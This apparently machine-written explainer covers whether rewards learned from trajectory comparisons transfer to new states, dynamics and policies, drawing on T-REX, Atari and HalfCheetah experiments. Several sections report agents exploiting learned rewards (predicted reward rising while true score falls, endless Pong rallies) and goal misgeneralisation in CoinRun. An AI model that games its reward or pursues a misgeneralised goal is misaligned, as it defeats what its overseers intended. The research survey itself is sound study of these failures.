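# Whether rewards learned from trajectory comparisons hold up in new states, dynamics and policies

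## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what it means for it to transfer

Preference-based reward learning is a machine-learning technique for training an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, when nobody has written the task down as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. A program uses their choices to fit a function, usually a neural network, that gives higher scores to the behaviour they picked. The agent then practises until it scores well. Engineers have used the method on Atari games, robots and the language models behind chatbots.

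The fitted reward function is separate from the agent's behaviour, so in principle someone can reuse it in a room with the furniture moved, on a robot with a damaged leg, or with a newer learning algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether it will still reward the right things in these cases.

### The parts of the problem

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a common test case. Its *state* is the position and speed of its body and joints at one instant. An *action* is the set of forces its motors apply next. The *dynamics*, here a physics simulator, turn a state and an action into the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives every step a number, such as the robot's speed to the right, and the *return* is the total of those numbers over an episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*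 (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives these standard definitions. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

The return often discounts later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the comparison method to deep neural networks, used a discount factor of 0.995 per step for its robots, so a reward a hundred steps away counted about 0.61 times as much as an immediate one.

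Rewarding speed to the right takes one line of code. Writing a formula for a good backflip, another of Hopper's tasks, is much harder, though most people can tell which of two attempts is better. The labellers therefore compared *segments*, short pieces of a *trajectory*, which is the full sequence of states and actions. For the running task, the instructions were to prefer the segment in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break rough ties by how high the centre was.

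### From a choice to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects such choices to a reward:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2. The function r̂ is the learned reward, and each sum runs over the steps of one segment. If the rewards add up to 3 in the first segment and 1 in the second, the probability is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Totals of 103 and 101 give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 0.5, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

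Fitting the reward means choosing r̂ to make the labellers' actual answers probable. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in D} \left[ \mu(1) \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right]$$

D is the comparison data. The label μ puts a weight of 1 on the segment the labeller chose and 0 on the other, or a half on each for a tie. In the example above, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the labeller picked the first segment and 2.13 if the labeller picked the second. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the total loss. The formula uses only each segment's total reward, so a labeller who disliked one stumble halfway through a segment cannot point to it. Training can isolate the stumble only by using comparisons that involve other segments, some with a stumble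 and some without.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as absolute. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every step does not change the preference probabilities if the two segments are the same length. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the network's output before giving it to the agent.

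The model also assumes that people don't care when in a clip something happens. As written, it implies that they almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84. A more basic assumption is that people judge a clip by adding up its reward. Proponents of a rival model reject this and hold that people judge how far each action fell short of the best one available. The Bradley–Terry version is still the default, and *PrefMoE* (2026) uses the same formula and loss.

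### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran the labelling, the reward fitting and the agent's training in parallel. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) divides this cycle into four phases, which makes it easier to follow. The details below come from the 2017 robot tasks.

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program cuts its trajectories into clips of 1.5 seconds, which is between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task. At the start the policy is random and the robot mostly flails.
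2. A labeller watches two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the last of these. To choose pairs worth asking about, it draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which three separately fitted reward networks disagree most.
3. The program refits the reward networks, each with two layers of 64 units, to the comparisons gathered so far, and averages their normalised outputs.
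4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy, with the predicted reward standing in for a real one.

Then the cycle starts again with a somewhat better policy, whose clips show behaviour that earlier clips did not. A quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After that the rate of labelling fell, reaching half its initial value after two million frames of training. This schedule balanced the need for a usable reward early against the need to correct it as the agent reached new states. Christiano and colleagues also removed other hints about the task, such as episodes that end when the robot falls over, so that only the comparisons guided the agent.

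Variants differ mainly in who or what supplies the labels and in what the network takes as input. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images together with text, supplies the labels for a simulated robot arm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave their network the screen image but not the action, so any two actions on the same screen received the same reward.

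Many experiments replace human labellers with a program that compares segments using a reward function the researchers chose and hid from the learner. This hidden function is the *true reward*, and the researchers also use it to measure how well the agent has done. The simulated labeller in Christiano and colleagues' experiments always chose the segment with more true reward. McKinney and colleagues' labeller chose at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it sometimes chose the worse segment, as a person might.

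The labels in the 2017 experiments covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The network scored the rest by extrapolating from that small share, and it did so from the first cycle on, before anyone had transferred the reward to a new setting.

### States that nobody compared

The loss is a sum over comparisons, and each comparison affects it only through the rewards at the steps of its two segments. Suppose no segment shows the Hopper robot lying on its back. Two reward functions that agree on every step in the comparison data then have the same loss, even if one gives −10 for lying on the back and the other gives +10. Adding more comparisons won't change this if none of them shows the robot on its back.

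If the learned reward were a table with one entry per state, states that were never compared would keep their starting values. A neural network shares weights between states, so training on the compared ones also changes its output on the others. This can help. For example, if labellers marked down lying on the side, the network will probably also give a low score to lying on the back, because the two positions are similar. But that second score comes from the network's architecture, input format, initial weights and training details, not from a labeller's judgement of lying on the back.

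In one of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, sharing weights between cells does very little to determine the reward in cells that appear in no comparison. The network receives the agent's position as a list of zeros with a single one marking the occupied cell, so each cell has its own first-layer weights. When a cell is absent from the comparisons, its input is zero throughout training, so the gradient for its weights is also zero and they keep their random initial values. The later layers, which training has changed, turn these random numbers into a reward. McKinney and colleagues call the reward in such places "largely unconstrained by the data".

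With continuous inputs, such as joint angles, the output away from the data has more of a pattern. A network of rectified linear units, the most common building block, computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Beyond the data there are no more creases, and the outermost piece extends indefinitely, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), such networks generally extrapolate well only if the target function is linear along each direction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a different pattern, in which the output often drifts towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. An agent that maximises reward can collect more by moving further from the data if the outermost piece slopes upwards, but not if the output is constant.

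The effect of a network's initial weights seems to vary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that copies of one architecture may settle on different solutions when their random starting weights and data order differ. In a toy example from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), however, networks with different random starting weights agreed almost everywhere, including far from any data. Agreement between several reward networks is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

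The same limitation applies beyond rewards. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for ordinary regression, where the data are noisy numbers instead of comparisons. Its running example is the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that nearly matches it between −π and π but departs from it outside that range. For at least one of two such functions, any test that uses only data from the training range identifies the function correctly with probability at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where n is the number of observations, ε is the typical gap between the functions on that range, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations and a gap one hundredth the size of the noise, this limit is 52%. More data raises the limit as long as the functions differ at all on the training range. If they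 agree there exactly, as the two Hopper rewards do, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data.

### Three kinds of change

The steps an agent goes through depend on where its episodes start, the dynamics and its policy. Comparison data come from particular settings of all three. Changing any one can take the agent to steps that nobody compared, even though the true reward has not changed. This mismatch between the comparison data and the steps to which someone later applies the learned reward is called *distribution shift*.

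**New states or starting conditions.** The physics stays the same, but Hopper starts on its side, for example, or a game loads an unfamiliar level. If the reward network takes camera images as input, a repainted room also counts, because the images are new even though everything moves as before. The size of the change also matters. Kirk and colleagues distinguish test conditions inside the training range, conditions outside it, and new combinations of familiar values.

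Under **new dynamics**, the same action in the same state can lead somewhere else. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested two such changes in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, an agent crosses a small maze where the way round a wall is on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the second, a four-legged "ant" robot learns to run, and then two of its front legs are shrunk and disabled. They learned their rewards from demonstrations, but the same tests can be applied to rewards learned from comparisons. New dynamics usually bring new states, since a crawling ant passes through postures that a running one never takes. They can also make the learned reward wrong in familiar states. For example, a reward for turning left at the wall works during training but misleads the agent once the way round is on the right.

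**A new policy in the same environment.** The floor, the robot and the starting position stay the same, but a different policy controls the robot, perhaps a fresh network with random weights or one trained with a stronger algorithm. It will fall in ways the old policy did not, and may find tricks the old policy never tried. Training can cause this change on its own. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the training loop is circular, because the reward shapes the policy and the policy determines which data the reward is fitted to. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same drift in language models, where engineers usually fit the reward to the initial policy's outputs and every training update then moves the policy further from those outputs.

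Experiments tend to mix these changes, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing how policies generalise. Of these, 42 vary the states and 19 vary the dynamics, but only one varies the dynamics alone.

### Two meanings of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two different procedures. One is to run a trained policy in the new setting. Kirk and colleagues study this as zero-shot policy transfer, and their definition rules out any further training there. The learned reward is used only in the earlier training, not during the run. A good result is therefore evidence that the policy is robust, but a researcher can learn little about the reward from it.

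The other procedure keeps the reward and discards the policy. A new policy is trained on the learned reward in the new setting, or a planner uses a model of the new dynamics to search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward. In the altered maze, a policy that only goes round on the left is of no use. A reward for being near the goal still applies, and an agent that can practise there may use it to find the new route. The well-known claim that rewards are inherently more transferable than policies, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Stuart Russell, concerns this second procedure. Fu and colleagues compare the two procedures with each other and with a benchmark policy trained on the true reward in the new setting, as does *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022).

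Training afresh takes longer, because the agent has to practise in the new setting or a good simulation of it. The learned reward also has to be roughly right over more behaviour, including all the agent's clumsy early attempts as well as its final route. If the reward is too low somewhere, the agent may miss something good, but if it is too high, training and planning both steer the agent towards the mistake, because both select for high predicted reward.

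The simplest test of this kind changes only the policy. The terms for it come from McKinney and colleagues. The *sampler* is the policy that trains alongside the reward and whose trajectories the labellers compare. When the sampler finishes training, the researchers stop collecting comparisons and updating the reward, which is then called a *frozen reward*. They then train a *relearner*, a new policy with random initial weights, on the frozen reward and measure its return under the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues had already run such a test on Atari games, using reward models from successful runs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) follows the same steps and compares the relearner with the sampler and with a policy trained on the true reward.

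McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward works only for its own sampler has not learned a reward function in any useful sense. At most, it learns a policy and uses the reward as a training aid. They grant that this may be enough for someone who needs a passable policy in exactly the training environment, since that person can keep the sampler and discard the reward.

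## The view that a learned reward carries over better than an imitated policy

The main reason to keep a learned reward is that it may still be right after the environment changes, when a policy copied from demonstrations would fail. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this claim in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper on working out a reward from observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes their description of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

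### The argument

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A policy gives an action for each state. The best action depends on the goal and also on the dynamics, so a policy is a set of answers worked out for one particular environment.
2. A reward describes only the goal.
3. If the dynamics change and the goal does not, the reward is still correct, but some of the policy's actions are now wrong.
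4. A planner or a reinforcement-learning algorithm can combine the old reward with the new dynamics and work out new answers. It can't do this from the policy alone, because a list of actions doesn't include what the actions were for.

The standard equation for the best achievable return keeps the two ingredients apart:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

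Here Q\*(s,a) is the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor and p gives the probability of each next state. The optimal policy picks the action with the highest Q\*, so it depends on both r and p. However, r can stay the same when p changes.

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its charging dock, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A short route takes three moves but crosses a wet patch, where the robot has a 10% chance of falling, which ends the episode. A dry route takes five moves. The short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9², or 0.73, and the dry one 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the best policy crosses the wet patch. If the chance of a fall rises to 30%, the short route is worth only 0.57. A copied policy would still cross the wet patch, while a planner with the same reward and the new probabilities would switch to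 the dry route.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a change in the noise of the dynamics to explain why a policy is fragile. It also considers an environment with extra states. The designer can probably extend the reward to cover those states, but may have to discard the policy.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, applied the idea to rewards learned from a user's feedback, including comparisons. They describe this approach as learning *what* to achieve separately from *how* to achieve it. They suggest that a learned reward might generalise more easily than behaviour, by analogy with their assumption that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. For instance, finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take a computer exponential time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

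The analogy is limited because round trips can be checked with an exact procedure, whereas a network that has learned to judge from examples may have learned something other than the intended criterion. Leike and colleagues consider distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward is intact.

### What the argument assumes

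Several things have to be true for the argument to work.

- The goal stays the same, and some reward function can express it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that this isn't always possible when the reward depends only on the current step, even if the task is just an ordering of trajectories. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and may turn left at both or right at both, but must not mix them. The totals for left-left and right-right add up to the same as those for left-right and right-left, so the two mixed routes can't both score lower than the permitted ones.
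- The learned reward captures the goal and not the route. A reward for turning left at the wall of a maze stores an old answer, just as a policy does. Ng and Russell already knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods that infer rewards from behaviour, this ambiguity rules out any guarantee of transfer to different dynamics, however small the difference.
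- The reward is right in the new states, including those that only a beginner stumbles into while practising. If the old and new environments let the agent reach very different states, there are no guarantees, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).
- Someone re-optimises in the new setting, with an algorithm that can find the new policy. Leike and colleagues point out that even with a correct reward an agent may explore too little, or meet rewards too rarely to learn from them.

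Re-optimising can still be useful. *DrS* (2024), a paper on reusable rewards for robot manipulation, gives changed dynamics as the main reason to keep a reward when a policy is already available. But it claims only that reusing or fine-tuning the old policy can be less efficient "in certain situations".

### T-REX: learning from poor demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that a reward fitted to comparisons can extrapolate. Its method, T-REX, uses the Bradley–Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss to fit a reward that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked of a few demonstrations. The demonstrations can all be bad. If runs of Breakout that clear five, ten and twenty bricks are ranked from worst to best in that order, a reward that rises with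 the number of bricks cleared explains the ranking and also gives a higher total to a run that clears a hundred. Rankings also remove one source of ambiguity, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration but not with one being better than another.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 full episodes from different stages in the training of an agent that learned from the game's true score using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ranked the episodes by score, which gives 66 comparisons, and in seven of the games cut out 6,000 pairs of clips between 50 and 100 observations long. They labelled each pair by the ranks of the full episodes, so some labels were wrong. The clip from the better episode never started earlier in the game than the other clip, which encouraged rewards that rise as the game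 progresses. In Enduro, a racing game, short clips didn't work, so they used 2,000 pairs of thinned-out full episodes instead.

The reward network's only input was the screen, with the score and the number of lives blacked out. Brown and colleagues fitted the network, froze it, and used it to train a PPO policy from scratch for 50 million frames, with no further comparisons.

They compared the result with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers which actions the demonstrator took between frames and trains a policy to copy them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. BCO used the same 12 episodes as T-REX. GAIL did badly with poor demonstrations, so they gave it ten episodes from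 the agent that had produced the best demonstration, including the actions, which the other two methods did not see. The table gives game scores, averaged over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 |
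| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 |

In seven games, T-REX beat both imitation methods, BCO and GAIL, as well as the best demonstration. The wins over BCO and GAIL are weaker evidence than they seem, because BCO was copying mediocre play and GAIL was already known to do badly on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. Beating the best demonstration is better evidence, because a perfect copy could not have done it.

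The robot results were more mixed. The goal was to run forward as far as possible. Brown and colleagues averaged five reward networks and added the simulator's usual penalty for using large forces. Trained from the worst nine trajectories, Hopper travelled 15.1 units, against 3.7 for the best demonstration and 15.9 for an agent trained on the true reward. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, travelled 46.9 units, against 12.5 for the best demonstration, but this was still far below the 199.1 that the true reward produced. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX travelled 4.9 units, against 1.6 for the best of a very poor set of demonstrations. With a larger and better set, whose best demonstration travelled 54.6 units, T-REX reached only 7.3 and BCO reached 26.6.

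### Where the extrapolation held

Brown and colleagues tested the reward itself by plotting predicted return against true return for many trajectories, including some much better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, predicted return kept rising with true return beyond the range of the demonstrations, as it should if the reward extrapolates well. In Space Invaders, the reward network gave its highest score to a screen with all the aliens destroyed, although no demonstration had reached that point.

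The relationship was weaker in the other three games. In Pong, the network came to reward long rallies that neither side won decisively. In Hero, where the player must get through a maze, blow up walls and rescue people, the agent scored nothing. In Q\*bert, the learned reward extrapolated poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable way of luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown and which happened to earn real points.

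T-REX also worked with less accurate rankings. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of videos to paid online workers and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These answers agreed with the true ranking between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. With demonstrations by novice human players, it beat the best player in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several objectives at once.

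Every policy in these experiments was trained from random weights on a frozen reward. T-REX succeeded in this setting, where a reward that works only for its own sampler would have failed. The range of the demonstrations, from very bad to mediocre play, probably helped, because the reward network was trained on the sort of behaviour a new agent starts with. By contrast, *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* argues that by the end of training, GAIL's classifier may no longer correctly score the bad policies it was trained on at the start, so it can give a new policy misleading rewards.

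### Nine Atari games with demonstrations and comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues tested learning from comparisons against imitation on nine Atari games. Six were standard test games, and the researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring at random makes very little progress in them. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game.

The policy first learned to copy these demonstrations. It then produced clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, for the first 500 comparisons. Training then ran for 500 rounds, each with 100,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the learned reward, followed by new comparisons and an update of the reward. The full version used 6,800 comparisons in total, and other versions used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A program that knew the game's score supplied most of the labels. The imitation baseline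 learned from the same demonstrations but used no comparisons or reinforcement learning.

The abstract reports that the agent beat imitation in seven of nine games, but the results section lists Private Eye as the only exception. In six games, the agent won no matter how few comparisons it had.

Private Eye is a detective game in which points are rare. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so the label is a tie and the reward network learns little from it. Even an agent that can see the true score struggles to beat imitation in this game. Adding comparisons badly hurt the agent's performance unless Ibarz and colleagues also generated automatic labels that preferred the demonstrator's clips to the agent's early ones. With those labels, the agent scored about 52,000 points, compared with the demonstrator's average of 72,415.

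Even where it beat imitation, the agent usually played worse than the human tester it had started by copying. It was superhuman only in Pong, where it scored 19 against the tester's best of 0, and in Enduro, where it scored 1,200 against the tester's 803. In Seaquest it scored about 500, while the tester averaged more than 74,000. The agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, partly because the comparisons didn't capture how much more a rescue at the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

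This experiment is weaker evidence than T-REX that learned rewards carry over. The agent had everything the imitator had, plus thousands of comparisons and 50 million steps of practice, so it would be expected to do better. It also received new comparisons throughout training, and in several games a new agent trained on the frozen reward did much worse.

### Tests in a changed environment

Beating a demonstrator in the same environment does not show that a learned reward will transfer to a new one. The agents in both sets of experiments reached states that the demonstrations had not covered, but the rules of the game or the physics of the robot stayed the same. Most direct tests under changed dynamics, including those in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used rewards learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

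Leike and colleagues base their suggestion about generalising rewards on a slightly different kind of test, reported by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. An agent moved coloured blocks around a grid to carry out instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The reward network used the instruction and an image of the grid to predict whether the agent had finished. It was trained on examples of completed instructions, and the agent's own attempts served as negative examples.

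After training their agent, Bahdanau and colleagues made every red square immovable. The agent could still carry out nearly all the instructions, but sometimes it had to bring another block to the red square instead of moving the red square. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the old policy's success rate dropped from 98% to 52%. Further training on the frozen reward in the altered grid raised it to 69.3%.

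The reward was good enough to recover a little over a third of the loss. It is unclear whether errors in the reward or too little practice account for the rest. The conditions were also favourable, because the network only classified states as finished or unfinished, and a red circle above a blue square looks the same whichever block the agent moved. The policy also started from its earlier training, so the reward didn't have to train a policy from scratch.

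### When a correct reward produces the wrong goal

A correct reward does not guarantee that the policy trained on it will pursue the right goal in a new setting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their skills there but use them to pursue a different goal. They call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a loss of ability, as when a robot falls over on unfamiliar ground.

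Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end. In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

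The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent had to open chests with keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

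This is a serious objection to anyone who expects a good reward to be enough by itself. But these experiments moved the policy to the new levels without training it further there. The reward was correct throughout, and would still have given 10 points for the coin in its new place and nothing for reaching the wall. An agent trained in the altered levels would find that running to the end often brought no reward. A planner that used the same reward to work out a new route in each level would not depend on the habit of running to the end.

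Langosco and colleagues' own results support the reply. The agent was much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In both cases the reward function stayed the same and only the levels changed.

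However, re-optimising requires someone to notice the change and retrain the agent before it does harm. The reply also relies on CoinRun's reward being a line of code that refers to the coin. A reward fitted to comparisons from the original levels might not. Every clip in which the agent reached the coin also showed it reaching the wall, so a reward for either would explain the labels equally well.

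Langosco and colleagues found something close to this inside their agent, which had an actor that chose actions and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and a coin made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

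A critic differs from a reward model in that it predicts the total reward still to come rather than the reward for the current step. But if a reward model made the same mistake, retraining the agent on its rewards would only teach the agent to run to the wall more reliably. To correct the mistake, labellers would have to compare clips from levels where the coin was somewhere else.

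## The view that a learned reward works only while new comparisons keep coming

In most of the successful experiments with comparisons, labellers kept judging the policy's newest behaviour while it learned. Sceptics think this is why the experiments worked. They see the learned reward as a training aid that new comparisons keep roughly accurate for the current policy's behaviour, and they argue that nobody should expect it to work for another policy once the comparisons stop. If they are right, the argument for keeping a learned reward fails even in the easiest case, where only the policy changes.

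### How new comparisons repair a reward

Suppose a reward network gives Hopper 5 points per step for hopping forwards, which is about right, but mistakenly gives it 8 for sliding on its back, which is worth nothing. If the policy starts to slide, clips of sliding appear in the next batch of comparisons. Labellers prefer the clips of hopping, and the refitted network gives sliding less than hopping. Ibarz and colleagues liken this to adversarial training, which improves a classifier by training it on examples that fool it.

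Now suppose the policy learned to hop early on and never slid. Nobody has compared any sliding, so the reward for sliding is still the mistaken 8, but this does no harm while only this policy uses the reward. The policy ends up hopping well, which makes the reward look good. A new policy with random weights will keep falling over early in training. If it happens to slide, it collects 8 points per step and would lose points by getting up, and a frozen reward gets no new comparisons to correct this.

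The sampler's success therefore shows only that this particular policy was not misled by any mistake in the reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes learned rewards as sometimes succeeding by luck in this way. Its reward networks learned from the true reward for each step an expert took, the most informative labels possible. Yet in a new environment with an object that destroyed the goal, one of these rewards would have led the agent to that object.

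### Comparisons from the start of training only

The earliest evidence comes from an ablation study, in which Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. They used 700 synthetic labels for each robot task, averaging the results over five runs, and 5,500 for most of the Atari games, averaging over three.

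This version did badly. In Pong it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the states a policy visits change as it improves, so a reward fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the task. An untrained Pong agent loses almost every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. That is enough to learn that losing is bad, but not that winning is good. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people have to give feedback throughout training.

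The ablation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it both stopped collecting new comparisons and took all the existing ones from a beginner's play. A fixed set of comparisons that included some good play might have been enough.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the reward only after all the comparisons had been collected. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 comparisons and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent seemed to have an advantage because it used the finished reward from its first step, while the original agent had learned from a reward that was still changing.

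The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Training curves for three games, with one run shown for each, show predicted reward rising while the game score falls sharply. These agents could clearly maximise the reward they had. They found behaviour that the network overrated, and with no new comparisons they kept doing it.

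The score also dropped at times during ordinary training while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but it then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward only after the comparisons had stopped, which is probably the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics' view.

They had also checked the reward models by plotting learned reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps played by the finished policies. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. It seems a learned reward can track the true reward closely on play by the policy trained with it and still mislead a new policy.

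However, Ibarz and colleagues report a large drop in only three of the nine games, so a new agent could apparently learn from a frozen reward in the other six. In the three games with a large drop, random exploration makes almost no progress, so the original agents had relied on human demonstrations. The comparisons in these games may have covered little besides the demonstrator's routes.

### Better samplers, worse relearners

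The Atari test takes up half a page of a longer paper, but McKinney and colleagues made relearning their main subject and tried to find out what makes it fail. They first tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large forces.

Each run of reward learning had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, or about 40 comparisons per round. Only the sampler's training time between rounds varied. Its total budget ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. Each budget had ten reward-learning runs, and each run's frozen reward was used to train five relearners, making 50 relearners per budget. The relearners used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and settings as the samplers.

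Samplers with more practice ran better, but their relearners ran worse. Judging the rewards by the sampler's return, the usual measure, would therefore have ranked the practice budgets in the wrong order.

To find out why, McKinney and colleagues looked at which clips the labeller had compared. After five rounds, a sampler with the largest budget has trained for 800,000 steps and one with the smallest budget for only 100,000, although both have supplied the same number of comparisons. In an example run with the largest budget, the clips were concentrated at high true reward. With the smallest budget, they were spread much more evenly from low to high reward. They suggest that the network trained with the largest budget overfits to fast running and has little information about the stages between flailing and running. A relearner has to get through those stages before the network's information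 about fast running is useful.

This hypothesis fits the results, but McKinney and colleagues did not test it directly, as they could have by putting early clips back into the crowded data. They also plot only the relearners' true return. Without the predicted return, it is hard to tell whether the relearners exploited the reward, as the Atari agents did, or never found the behaviour it rewarded most.

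The effect did not appear in a simpler environment, a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. More training for the sampler improved both policies until they levelled off, and the relearners did slightly better than their samplers. This happened even though the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps, as measured by EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions while ignoring differences that leave the best policy unchanged. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the sampler may either find the best policy for the current reward in every round, leaving the relearner nothing to discover, or explore so little that reward learning fails completely.

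All these labels came from a program, and the true rewards were simple. In HalfCheetah the true reward is close to a linear function of the network's inputs. It's worrying that relearning fails even there, but McKinney and colleagues say they don't know whether the failures in more complex tasks such as Atari have the same cause.

### Phantom rewards in an unvisited room

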